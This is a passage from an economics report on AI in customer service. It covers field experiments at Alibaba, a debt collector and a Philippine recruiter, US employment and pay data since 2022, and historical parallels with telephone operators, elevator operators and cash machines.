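| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | *−3.2 points* | −0.52 |

The AI finished 3,874 chats alone, or about 0.6% of chats in the study. These would normally count as successes in a resolution rate, but customers rated them almost a point lower than similar chats with people. If customers were equally likely to leave a rating after each kind of chat, the ones the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated, since it seems to have solved their problems about as often as a person would have.

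Human agents did not always solve customers' problems either. Across the whole dataset, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. If that rate also applied to the chats the AI finished alone, the AI solved the problem in little more than half of them.

Workers who took over a chat from the AI could usually rescue it if the problem was technical. If the customer was already frustrated, the workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned the same for an AI-eligible chat however well it went. But this was also true of chats with technical problems, where they tried harder.

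Some of the apparent harm probably comes from differences between customers. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, but they could not know which customers who dealt only with people would have become frustrated with the AI. An irritable customer might have given a person a low rating too. The comparison between the two groups of workers avoids this problem, so the overall fall of 0.41 points is more reliable than the figures in the table.

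The test is also more than two years old, and language models have improved a lot since then. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Sales can fall sharply when a chatbot tells customers what it is. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as much as skilled employees, and four times as much as inexperienced ones, when customers did not know it was a chatbot. When it identified itself at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%.

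A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied calls to 11,000 drivers on a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine, and more likely to respond if it sounded more human, for example by using interjections.

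The most likely reason for the difference is that a driver looking for work can gain from the call, while most people who get a sales call want it to end. Learning that the caller is a machine gives them an easy excuse to hang up. A customer who contacts a company about a refund is more like the driver, so the 80% fall is probably a poor guide to customer service.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied debt collection at a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to an AI caller for the first five days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers had. Human callers then took over every case and narrowed the gap to 0.8 points by day 30, but the gap hardly shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also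 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

Part of the initial gap arose because human callers phoned borrowers nearly one more time a day than the AI did. Even on the first call that borrowers answered, though, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the AI called, and borrowers broke promises to the AI more often. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine.

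The lender's software dated from around 2021, and current models converse far better. In blind tests reported in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales (2025)*, an AI built on a language model came close to human sales staff on routine parts of a call but was less persuasive. Better models may have closed that gap, but it is less clear that they would make people feel more bound by a promise to a machine.

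### Choosing between a machine and a person

Jabarian and Henkel provide the best evidence of what people choose. They worked with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires call-centre workers for American and European companies, so the applicants were seeking the kind of customer service jobs that AI may replace. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. It gave 40,103 applicants an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 an interview with a person, and let 13,396 choose. The agent always said at the start that it was an AI, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

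Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants the AI interviewed and 8.70% of those a person interviewed, a relative difference of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for a month. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) find that the people hired were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that results from one company and one kind of job may not apply elsewhere.

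In a survey, 61% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. In the transcripts, the AI covered more of the required topics on average, and Jabarian and Henkel argue that it helped by asking questions more consistently than 131 different recruiters could.

Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI, but this figure should be read with caution. If applicants did not choose in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so anyone who preferred a person had to tell the AI. Applicants who chose the AI also had lower test scores on average, and some may have expected to make a better impression on it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study that treats the choice as strategic in this way.

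About 22% of applicants preferred a person when they had a choice. Among those assigned to the AI without a choice, only 5% ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to it. This suggests that roughly one applicant in six would have preferred a person but went ahead with the AI anyway. A company that counted only hang-ups would therefore underestimate how many people prefer a person.

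Satisfaction scores were nearly the same in both groups, although applicants found the AI less natural. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the other group. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it, so these results are weaker evidence than the applicants' choices. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the study ended.

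Consumers sound more hostile to AI in surveys. *B2C Buyer Experience* (2026), a survey of American consumers by the software company Invoca, found that 83% thought it mattered that a company's AI identified itself. In 2025, 60% said they felt forced to deal with a company's AI most or all of the time, and this fell only slightly in 2026.

These answers are consistent with the choices in the Philippines. Someone can want to know that an interviewer is a machine and still choose it, perhaps because it is quicker or less intimidating. People can also object to being forced to use a machine they would have chosen freely. Surveys seem more useful for learning what annoys customers than for predicting how many will refuse to use AI. The experiments suggest that refusal depends on what customers want from the conversation.

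### What still limits these systems

Connections to a company's other software are often a bigger obstacle than the language model. My AskAI says one of its customers raised its resolution rate from 24% to 80% with the same product by changing the setup. The review lists three things that matter most: how much of the company's knowledge the AI can search, which other systems it can use, and when it hands over to a person. Handling a refund is an interdependent task, like switching telephone calls, because orders, payments and stock records must change together. Connecting software is usually much quicker than rewiring a telephone exchange, but it may still take a long time at a company with old or badly documented systems.

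Technical failures are still common enough to matter. The voice agent in the interview study had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. A recruiter can call an applicant back after a technical problem, but in customer service a mistaken refund or account cancellation may be harder to correct.

Letting an AI issue refunds also creates an opportunity for fraud. Jabarian and Henkel mention the risk that job applicants will read from a script or repeat words they expect the AI to reward. A dishonest customer could do the same. An AI applies the same rules in every conversation, so a false story that works once may work many times before anyone notices. A company can limit its losses by setting a maximum refund or having an employee approve unusual ones, but every such rule leaves more work for people.

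Companies may also have to pay when their chatbots give customers wrong information. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, but a company that gives thousands of customers the same wrong answer could owe much more.

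Customers tend to see responsibility the same way. Sullivan (2026) reports that 38% of consumers blame only the company when its AI fails and another 30% blame both the company and the AI, while 14% blame the firm that supplied the software.

Guaranteeing customers access to a person limits how far a company can cut its staff. Klarna has promised that customers will always be able to reach a person, so it must employ enough people to answer them, including at busy times. A law requiring this of every company would have the same effect only if it also limited waiting times. Otherwise a company could comply with a few employees and a long queue, and many of the customers who gave up waiting would go back to the AI.

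## Customer service jobs and pay since 2022

In May 2023 American employers had about 2.86 million customer service representatives, 50% more than twenty years earlier. Two years later they had roughly 2.6 million. The decline began at about the time companies started using conversational AI to serve customers, but it also followed a sharp rise in interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

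### How many people do this work

| Year | Jobs, from employers (May) | Full-time workers, from households |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,902,850 | |
| 2021 | | 1,864,000 |
| 2022 | | 2,096,000 |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | about 2.7 million | 1,935,000 |
| 2025 | about 2.6 million | 1,927,000 |

The first employer figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*, and the second from its 2023 edition. The last two are estimates based on the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, which reports that employers cut 130,180 of these jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. Each household figure is the sum of FRED's counts of women and men.

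Customer service employment fell by about a tenth between 2023 and 2025 in both the employer and household surveys. Employers reported a loss of about 5% in each year, but in the household survey nearly all of the fall came in 2024. Women held about two-thirds of the full-time jobs in 2023 and accounted for almost four-fifths of the loss.

India had an estimated 500,000 call-centre workers in the early 2000s, and the Philippines had about a million in 2015, but these estimates are too old to show what has happened since 2022. Philippine employers were still hiring in 2025. The recruitment firm that tested an AI interviewer that year made thousands of job offers.

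### What the official projection assumes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, a guide for job seekers updated in August 2026, projects a fall from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs, according to the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The bureau expects self-service systems and mobile apps to take over simple requests, especially in shops. It also expects some companies to keep their own service centres for complicated matters, such as confirming what an insurance policy covers.

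The projected loss is 141,800 jobs in ten years. Employers reported losing nearly that many in the single year to May 2025.

One reason for the difference is how the bureau treats new technology. According to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it has convincing evidence. It has no data on how AI's effect on productivity will differ between industries, and it prefers not to guess. The note describes these methods as "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. The bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections cannot show mass unemployment, whatever happens to customer service.

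The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* defends the historical assumption on the grounds that employers usually need time to fit new technology into their work. That was true of the telephone companies. But the projection is a poor guide to whether AI will be different, because the bureau mostly assumed it won't be. An industry adviser writing in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) expects the number of jobs to fall by closer to 10% over the decade. American employers had already cut about that share between 2023 and 2025.

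The bureau also ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. Customer service representatives are among the 206 occupations in the highest category, according to TechInformed. They rank second, behind computer programmers, on Anthropic's measure, with more than 70% of their tasks exposed, according to CMSWire's *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI*.

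The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* lists several reasons why exposure is not a prediction of job losses. The underlying scores treat each task as independent, so they leave out the interdependence that delayed the adoption of dial telephones. They also don't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. The economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used exposure scores with changes in employment and found that, on one of them, the more exposed occupations had tended to grow slightly faster.

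### How jobs disappear without layoffs

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) cites industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year and that each departure costs an American company $10,000 to $20,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection implies a much lower figure. The bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, or about 11% of the jobs, all to replace people who move to a different occupation or stop working. Someone who quits one call centre for another adds to the industry's turnover but isn't counted in the bureau's figure. Many representatives also work in shops and offices, where turnover may be lower than in call centres.

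If a share $s$ of the staff leaves each year, an employer can cut its staff by a share $c$ without dismissing anyone, as long as $c$ is no larger than $s$. It has to reduce its hiring by

$$\frac{c}{s}$$

A call centre with 60% annual turnover can shrink by 5% in a year by hiring about 8% fewer people than usual. Only about 11% of workers leave the occupation each year, so the same cut across the whole occupation means taking on about 45% fewer newcomers. Existing workers can often move to another employer, but people trying to enter the occupation find far fewer openings. Turnover protects long-serving staff less, as it did at the telephone companies.

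These losses are easy to miss in statistics on layoffs and vacancies, because a company that abolishes a post when an agent resigns records neither. Across the American economy, 3.1 million people quit in July 2026 and employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Low layoff rates, which Schickling cites as evidence that AI is not destroying many jobs, are weak evidence about an occupation that can lose a twentieth of its jobs in a year without any layoffs.

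Job advertisements are more useful because they show what employers are trying to do. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* uses data from the job site Indeed to show that customer service advertisements are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs are still above theirs. But advertisements don't measure hiring exactly either. One advertisement can fill fifty jobs, and a company with fewer resignations will advertise less even if its staff is not shrinking.

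### What an AI assistant did for support agents

The best-known study of AI in customer service, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small businesses for a large software company. The AI tool used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. It suggested replies during chats and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents using it still answered customers themselves and could edit or ignore its suggestions. The AI's developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

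The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It had only two trainers and a limited budget, so agents on the same team started using the tool at different times. In all, 1,636 agents used it.

A simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never had it resolved 1.7, but the first group had already been faster, at about 2.0. The study therefore estimates

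$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The outcome $y_{it}$ is the number of problems agent $i$ resolves per hour in month $t$. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, and $\beta$ is the tool's effect on problems resolved per hour. The term $\delta_t$ covers anything that affects all agents that month, such as tax season, while $\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual ability and $X_{it}$ is the agent's experience. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.30 problems an hour, a gain of 15%. Managers chose who got the tool, which could bias the result, but a randomised pilot with about 50 workers produced a similar estimate.

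| | Before | Change with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | *+1.3 points* |

The last change, in italics, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Customer satisfaction hardly moved.

Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, resolving about 30% more problems an hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

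The agents seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. The software helped most with moderately rare problems, probably because agents already knew how to handle common ones.

The effect on employment is unclear. If the number of enquiries stayed the same, a 15% gain would let a company answer them with 13% fewer hours. But a tool that makes a beginner useful in two months also makes beginners cheaper to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, so they could not tell which effect was larger. They found that fewer agents left, mainly because new ones stayed longer. That is good for the agents, but a company that wants a smaller staff can rely less on resignations.

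### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared hiring in occupations with high and low exposure to AI across the American economy, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of workers. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, according to Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. Customer service agents and software developers were among those affected.

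The gap has since widened. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers put it at 15% in the data to July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, by their current measure. The 19% is not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the others, and

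$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

which is 19% below where it would have been with equal growth. About half the gap therefore comes from growth in other jobs.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring. Part of the contrast between age groups may reflect when their members were hired. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026, so its size depended almost entirely on recent hiring, while older groups include many people hired years ago. A general hiring slowdown would therefore show up among the youngest workers first, even if employers did not prefer older workers. But a general slowdown cannot explain why young workers fell behind only in exposed occupations.

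The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work. This fits the difference between a chatbot that replies in place of an agent and the assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. However, the payroll study covers many occupations and does not isolate customer service.

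Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used. Some estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also depend heavily on how the researchers set up the calculation.

Government records can provide a separate check on whether hiring or departures caused the change. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses them to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, and the present period with past recessions. Its method must account for people who start and leave a job within the same quarter, because they add to both hires and departures without changing employment. Call centres probably have many such workers.

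### Why Danish workplaces show no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, in late 2023 and late 2024. The second survey had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

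Pay and hours changed about as much for workers who used chatbots as for those who did not, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Employment also did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. For customer support workers alone, there was also no significant effect, but the margin of error was much wider.

Denmark did have the same decline in early-career employment as the United States, in customer support among other occupations. But young people's share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI, and the study can rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged it, so at most AI adoption could have lowered young people's share of all these jobs by

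$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14$$

percentage points, when the actual fall was about 0.6.

This is strong evidence that giving office workers a chatbot had not reduced employment by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about systems that answer customers directly. The survey asked about chatbots that employees use, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that customer support staff often work within fixed IT systems that leave little room for chatbots. Most large customer service deployments also came later.

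The study can also miss job losses at outsourced call centres. Suppose a Danish retailer installs an AI agent and cancels its contract with a call centre abroad. The retailer's own employment doesn't change, and the foreign workers who lose their jobs are not in Danish records. Even if the call centre were in Denmark, the study could record the losses at a workplace that had never adopted AI.

A 2% limit also allows for more displacement than it seems to. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) works with the relation

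$$\Delta \log L = -q\,D\,u$$

where $L$ is employment, $u$ is the share of workers who use AI, $D$ is the share of their hours they spend using it, and $q$ is the amount of labour lost for each hour of use. One of its American estimates puts $D$ at 0.22. In Denmark, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, and nearly twice as many at workplaces that did. A difference of 40 points in $u$ would mean that staff at the second group spent about 9% more of their hours with AI ($0.22 \times 0.4 \approx 0.09$). If every hour of use had eliminated almost a quarter of an hour of paid work, employment would have fallen by only 2%. The calculation mixes figures from two countries and is very rough, but it shows that a small total effect can hide fairly large savings on the tasks where people actually use AI.

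### Interest rates, the pandemic, offshoring or AI

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Hiring falls most in industries that depend on borrowing, and recovers as rates ease | The gap for young workers kept widening long after rates peaked |
| End of the pandemic boom | Employment returns to its earlier level and then steadies | Full-time employment is close to its 2021 level, but postings are below their pre-pandemic level |
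| Offshoring | Jobs grow in India and the Philippines as they disappear in the US | Headcounts are too old to tell; one adviser reports jobs returning to the US |
| AI | Losses are largest where AI does the task itself, and at companies that use it | True of American occupations, but not of Danish workplaces |

Interest rates are the least convincing of these explanations for the gap among young workers. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affect total employment but find little sign that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap remains when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms. Interest rates could still have affected customer service employment as a whole, since a company short of money may cut service staff of every age.

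The pandemic is a better explanation. Full-time employment rose by 16% between 2021 and 2023, and most of that increase had disappeared by 2024. Few large companies had given their customers chatbots built on language models by then, which means much of the early fall came too soon for AI to have caused it. In the payroll data, however, young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, and then fell below it. The pandemic may explain the drop in the total number of customer service workers better than it explains the age gap.

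Job losses from offshoring are hard to separate from those caused by AI because AI can make offshoring easier. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the AI assistant improved agents' written English, particularly outside the United States. If this leads a company to move work to a cheaper country, an American worker loses a job partly because of AI, even though a person still does the work. However, the adviser in Contact Center Pipeline describes companies bringing work back because of rising wages abroad, uneven quality and concerns about data security, but gives no figures. Annual headcounts from the main offshore countries would help to separate the two effects, since offshoring should raise them and AI that answers customers should lower them.

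The pattern across occupations is some evidence that AI has reduced employment. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 18 occupations that it thought AI might affect. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, combined employment in these occupations fell by 1.6% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs, so customer service must account for at least four-fifths of that net loss. The Daily Herald also cites Goldman Sachs economists, who found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI can substitute for workers and had fallen more gradually elsewhere.

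Schickling argues that the slowdown in hiring is broad and that occupations highly exposed to AI have grown as fast as others. Customer service jobs could be shrinking even if that is true on average. Levanon finds that clerical and sales jobs are falling sharply while many professional jobs are growing, although both groups are exposed according to their scores.

Employers may also be hiring fewer people because they expect AI to do the work later. Humlum and Vestergaard raise this possibility, but their comparison would not detect it, because a company can freeze hiring before it adopts AI. destinationCRM's *AI Is Causing a Major Shift in Customer Service* cites research in which 42% of businesses and technology professionals said their organisations were trying to cut costs by investing in AI and other automation.

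The most likely explanation is that the end of the pandemic boom caused much of the fall in customer service jobs up to 2024, and that AI, or the expectation of it, has contributed more since then. The explanation for the period since 2024 is much less certain, because the household survey shows almost no fall in 2025.

### Pay and workload for those who remain

Median pay for customer service representatives rose 13%, from $19.08 an hour in May 2023 to $21.53 in May 2025, even though employers were cutting these jobs. Forrester reports that pay growth slowed to low single digits after 2023 and stopped from May 2025. According to destinationCRM, most of the pay growth since 2020 came in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff.

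Part of the increase in the official median may come from the loss of badly paid jobs. In 2025, representatives earned a median of $17.96 an hour in shops, $17.68 at business support firms, which include outsourced call centres, and $22.47 in insurance. If 50 agents earn $18 an hour and another 50 earn $23, the average is $20.50. Eliminating 20 of the lower-paid jobs raises the average to about $21.13, although nobody has had a raise. Both the bureau and destinationCRM expect retail jobs to be among the hardest hit, so this effect could continue to make pay look better than it is.

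Studies that compare workers directly find little effect on pay in either direction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find an adjustment in employment but not in base pay, which excludes bonuses. At the software company with the AI assistant, managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income, so base pay data could miss a substantial change. In Denmark, 97.7% of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings.

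The evidence on workload is mixed. Agents with the assistant handled more chats at once, which is more demanding, but customers were more polite to them and asked for a manager less often. In Denmark, 85% of users across the 11 occupations spent the time they saved on other tasks. Between 8% and 17% had taken on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. The workers in both studies had help from AI. Agents who receive only the calls a machine could not handle may have a harder time, but neither study measured that.

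### Where displaced workers can go

No study appears to have followed customer service workers who lost their jobs to AI. The closest evidence is again from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard tracked people employed at a workplace before chatbots arrived, whether or not they stayed there. By the end of 2024, those whose employers encouraged AI were no more likely than others to have lost hours or changed occupation. This suggests that few had lost their jobs because of AI, so the study offers little evidence about what happens to people who do.

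Young women who missed out on switchboard work could become secretaries, but many of the jobs that most resemble customer service today are shrinking.

| Occupation | Median pay, 2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | $44,770 | −5.3% |
| General office clerks | $45,010 | −6.0% |
| Tellers | $43,030 | −13.2% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | $38,010 | −1.7% |
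| Retail salespersons | $35,410 | −0.3% |
| Computer user support specialists | $61,860 | −3.5% |

The work of medical secretaries is fairly similar, and their numbers are growing. The bureau also expects jobs in health care support to increase 13.3% by 2035, but those jobs often involve physical care, which is a bigger change for someone used to answering telephones.

Shrinking occupations still hire. The bureau forecasts 289,500 customer service openings a year, about twenty times the average annual job loss it projects. For now, an experienced agent who loses a job can probably find another in customer service, but the employment figures will not show whether the new job has lower pay or worse hours.

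## Who received the gains

A company that automates a job stops paying a wage and starts paying for a machine. If the machine costs less, the difference can go to the company's owners as profit, to the machine's maker, to customers as lower prices or better service, or to the remaining employees as higher pay. There is much less evidence on how companies divided this money than on how many jobs they cut.

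### What decides the split

Suppose a company pays $1 in wages each time an employee answers an enquiry, and a machine that answers equally well costs 40 cents per answer to build and run. The machine saves 60 cents per answer. A manufacturer with no competitors can charge almost $1 per answer and keep nearly all of that saving. If several manufacturers compete, the price falls towards 40 cents and the company saves money, until its own competitors install the same machine and lower their prices, which passes the gain to customers. A regulator can make a monopoly lower its prices, and a union can bargain for part of the saving as higher pay or severance.

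Some automation produces almost no gains to divide because it replaces workers while barely lowering costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the machines involved "so-so technologies" and think they threaten employment and wages more than highly productive machines do.

Suppose a company pays ten agents a total of $2,000 a day and a machine can do half their work. If the machine costs $960 a day, agents lose $1,000 in wages and the company saves $40. Even if customers received the whole $40 and spent it on services whose entire price goes to wages, that would replace only 4% of the lost wages. The machine's maker also employs people, though probably with different skills. If the machine cost $200 a day, the saving would be $800. Spending that money elsewhere might benefit other workers, but the agents who lost their jobs would be no better off.

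In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as an example of a so-so technology, because people generally thought it was poor. They wrote before companies had conversational AI, so their example doesn't show whether current systems are also so-so technologies.

A company can also profit from a machine that leaves the economy worse off. MIT's *Study* describes newer research in which Acemoglu and Restrepo find that American firms have often automated the jobs of people who earned more than similar workers elsewhere. Suppose a company pays an agent $25 an hour, the agent would produce and earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the agent's work for $22. If the machine replaces the agent, the company saves $3 an hour and the agent loses $5, so together they are $2 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this targeting offset 60–90% of the productivity gains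 from automation between 1980 and 2016. Such losses are probably a bigger problem at a unionised telephone company than at a call centre where pay is already low.

### Telephone rates and the work of dialling

Regulators set the Bell companies' rates by limiting their return on capital. In simplified form, the yearly revenue a regulator allows is

$$R = O + D + rK$$

where $O$ is running costs such as wages, $D$ is depreciation, $K$ is the value of the company's equipment and $r$ is the permitted rate of return. Suppose operators cost a telephone company $100,000 a year. It replaces them with a switch that costs $800,000, lasts 20 years and needs $20,000 of maintenance a year. If the permitted return is 7%, the allowed revenue in the first year is $20,000 + $40,000 + $56,000 = $116,000. The company has cut its running costs by 80% and can still ask for higher rates. If the switch cost $600,000,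 allowed revenue would be $92,000 and rates should fall.

Newspapers of the time reported that rates usually rose at a cutover, sometimes "to cover the installation cost". Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that AT&T did not pass its savings on to customers. The increases are good evidence that customers didn't get cheaper service straight away, but weaker evidence that AT&T's owners made an unusual profit. The $56,000 in the example has to cover the return that investors could have earned elsewhere on their $800,000. Manual switching was also becoming harder to run in big cities, so rates there might have risen even further without the dial.

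AT&T's ownership of its equipment maker, Western Electric, makes the split harder to trace. When a regional company bought a switch, any profit on the sale stayed within the group. The purchase price then became part of the capital on which the regional company could earn a return. Customers could therefore have paid twice for an overpriced switch, through Western Electric's profit and the regional company's return on the inflated price. This shows that AT&T had an opportunity to overcharge, but not how much it did so.

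Feigenbaum and Gross cite research showing that AT&T also shifted fixed costs from long-distance service, which federal regulators oversaw, to local service, which stricter state regulators oversaw, and used those costs to justify higher local rates. People who mostly made local calls may have paid for equipment that long-distance callers used too.

Dialling also required some effort from customers. By the 1920s Americans were making more than 65 million calls a day. If callers had dialled all of them, and each had taken five seconds more effort than asking an operator, customers would have done about 90,000 hours of extra work a day, or 11,000 eight-hour shifts. Telephone companies employed more than 180,000 operators in 1930. Some of them handled long-distance calls, which early dial systems did not automate, but dialling clearly eliminated much more work than it moved to customers.

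Faster connections were worth little by comparison. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that they saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, which is under two seconds a call for a business that makes ten calls a day on 300 days a year. Customers may have gained more from privacy and from night service in small towns, but nobody seems to have estimated the value of either.

Some of AT&T's saving came from its operators, who lost most of their pay advantage over their neighbours after a cutover. To the extent that operators had earned more than their skills would have earned them elsewhere, this saving was a transfer from them to AT&T and did not make the economy more efficient.

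Callers got lower long-distance prices later, when AT&T faced competition. Speech recognition can't have caused much of the price drop up to 1992, since AT&T announced its nationwide speech recognition system only in March of that year. Competition probably led AT&T to pass some of the system's later savings on to callers, but there is no estimate of how much.

### Elevator owners and their tenants

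An elevator operator cost about $1,000 a year in 1927. New driverless elevators cost only slightly more than new elevators with operators, so an owner putting up a building in the 1950s could recover the extra cost quickly. Converting an old building was a harder decision. If the conversion cost $15,000 per elevator and saved two operators' wages at the 1927 rate, it would pay for itself in seven and a half years, before interest. If the elevator ran only in the daytime and had one operator, it would take 15 years.

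Who kept the saving afterwards depended mostly on the lease. An owner who charged a fixed rent kept all of it until the lease ended, while tenants who paid a share of the building's running costs benefited immediately. When leases came up for renewal, owners would have had to pass on some of the saving as lower rent if nearby offices were empty, but would have kept rents the same if offices were scarce. In the long run, lower running costs should have encouraged developers to build more, which would have brought rents down.

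Nobody seems to have estimated how building owners, tenants and elevator makers divided the savings from automatic elevators. The total was probably small for the country. There were 60,000 fewer elevator operators in 1970 than in 1950, and at $5,000 each they would have earned $300 million a year, or about $1.50 per American. The true saving was larger, because taller cities would have needed more operators than in 1950, but it was still minor compared with what Americans spent on rent.

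Elevator passengers took on very little work, since pressing a button is about as easy as telling an operator which floor you want. But they lost the operator's help and watchfulness, which some valued. People in upper Manhattan fought to keep attendants in their subway elevators because they wanted someone to be there. A calculation based on wages alone omits the value of that presence.

### Twenty-seven cents or $1.07

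Oks writes that each cash machine transaction cost a bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller transaction. He gives these figures while discussing Citibank's investment in the late 1970s, but they seem to come from a later period. A chart in the Senate Banking Committee's *ATM's Cut Bank Transaction Costs* gives the same figures and cites Gemini Consulting, 1996.

| Type of transaction | Average cost to the bank |
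|---|---|
| Teller, all transactions | $1.07 |
| Teller, cheque deposit | $0.75 |
| Telephone | $0.35 |
| Debit card | $0.29 |
| Cash machine | $0.27 |

The $1.07 is an average of everything tellers did, including work that no cash machine could do. Depositing a cheque with a teller cost only 75 cents, so the saving on a simple transaction was probably less than the 80 cents in the usual comparison. The Boston Fed cites *Wall Street Journal* figures of 40 cents for a machine and between 90 cents and $2 for a teller. All these estimates depend on how accountants spread the cost of buildings and computers over millions of transactions, but machines were clearly cheaper per transaction.

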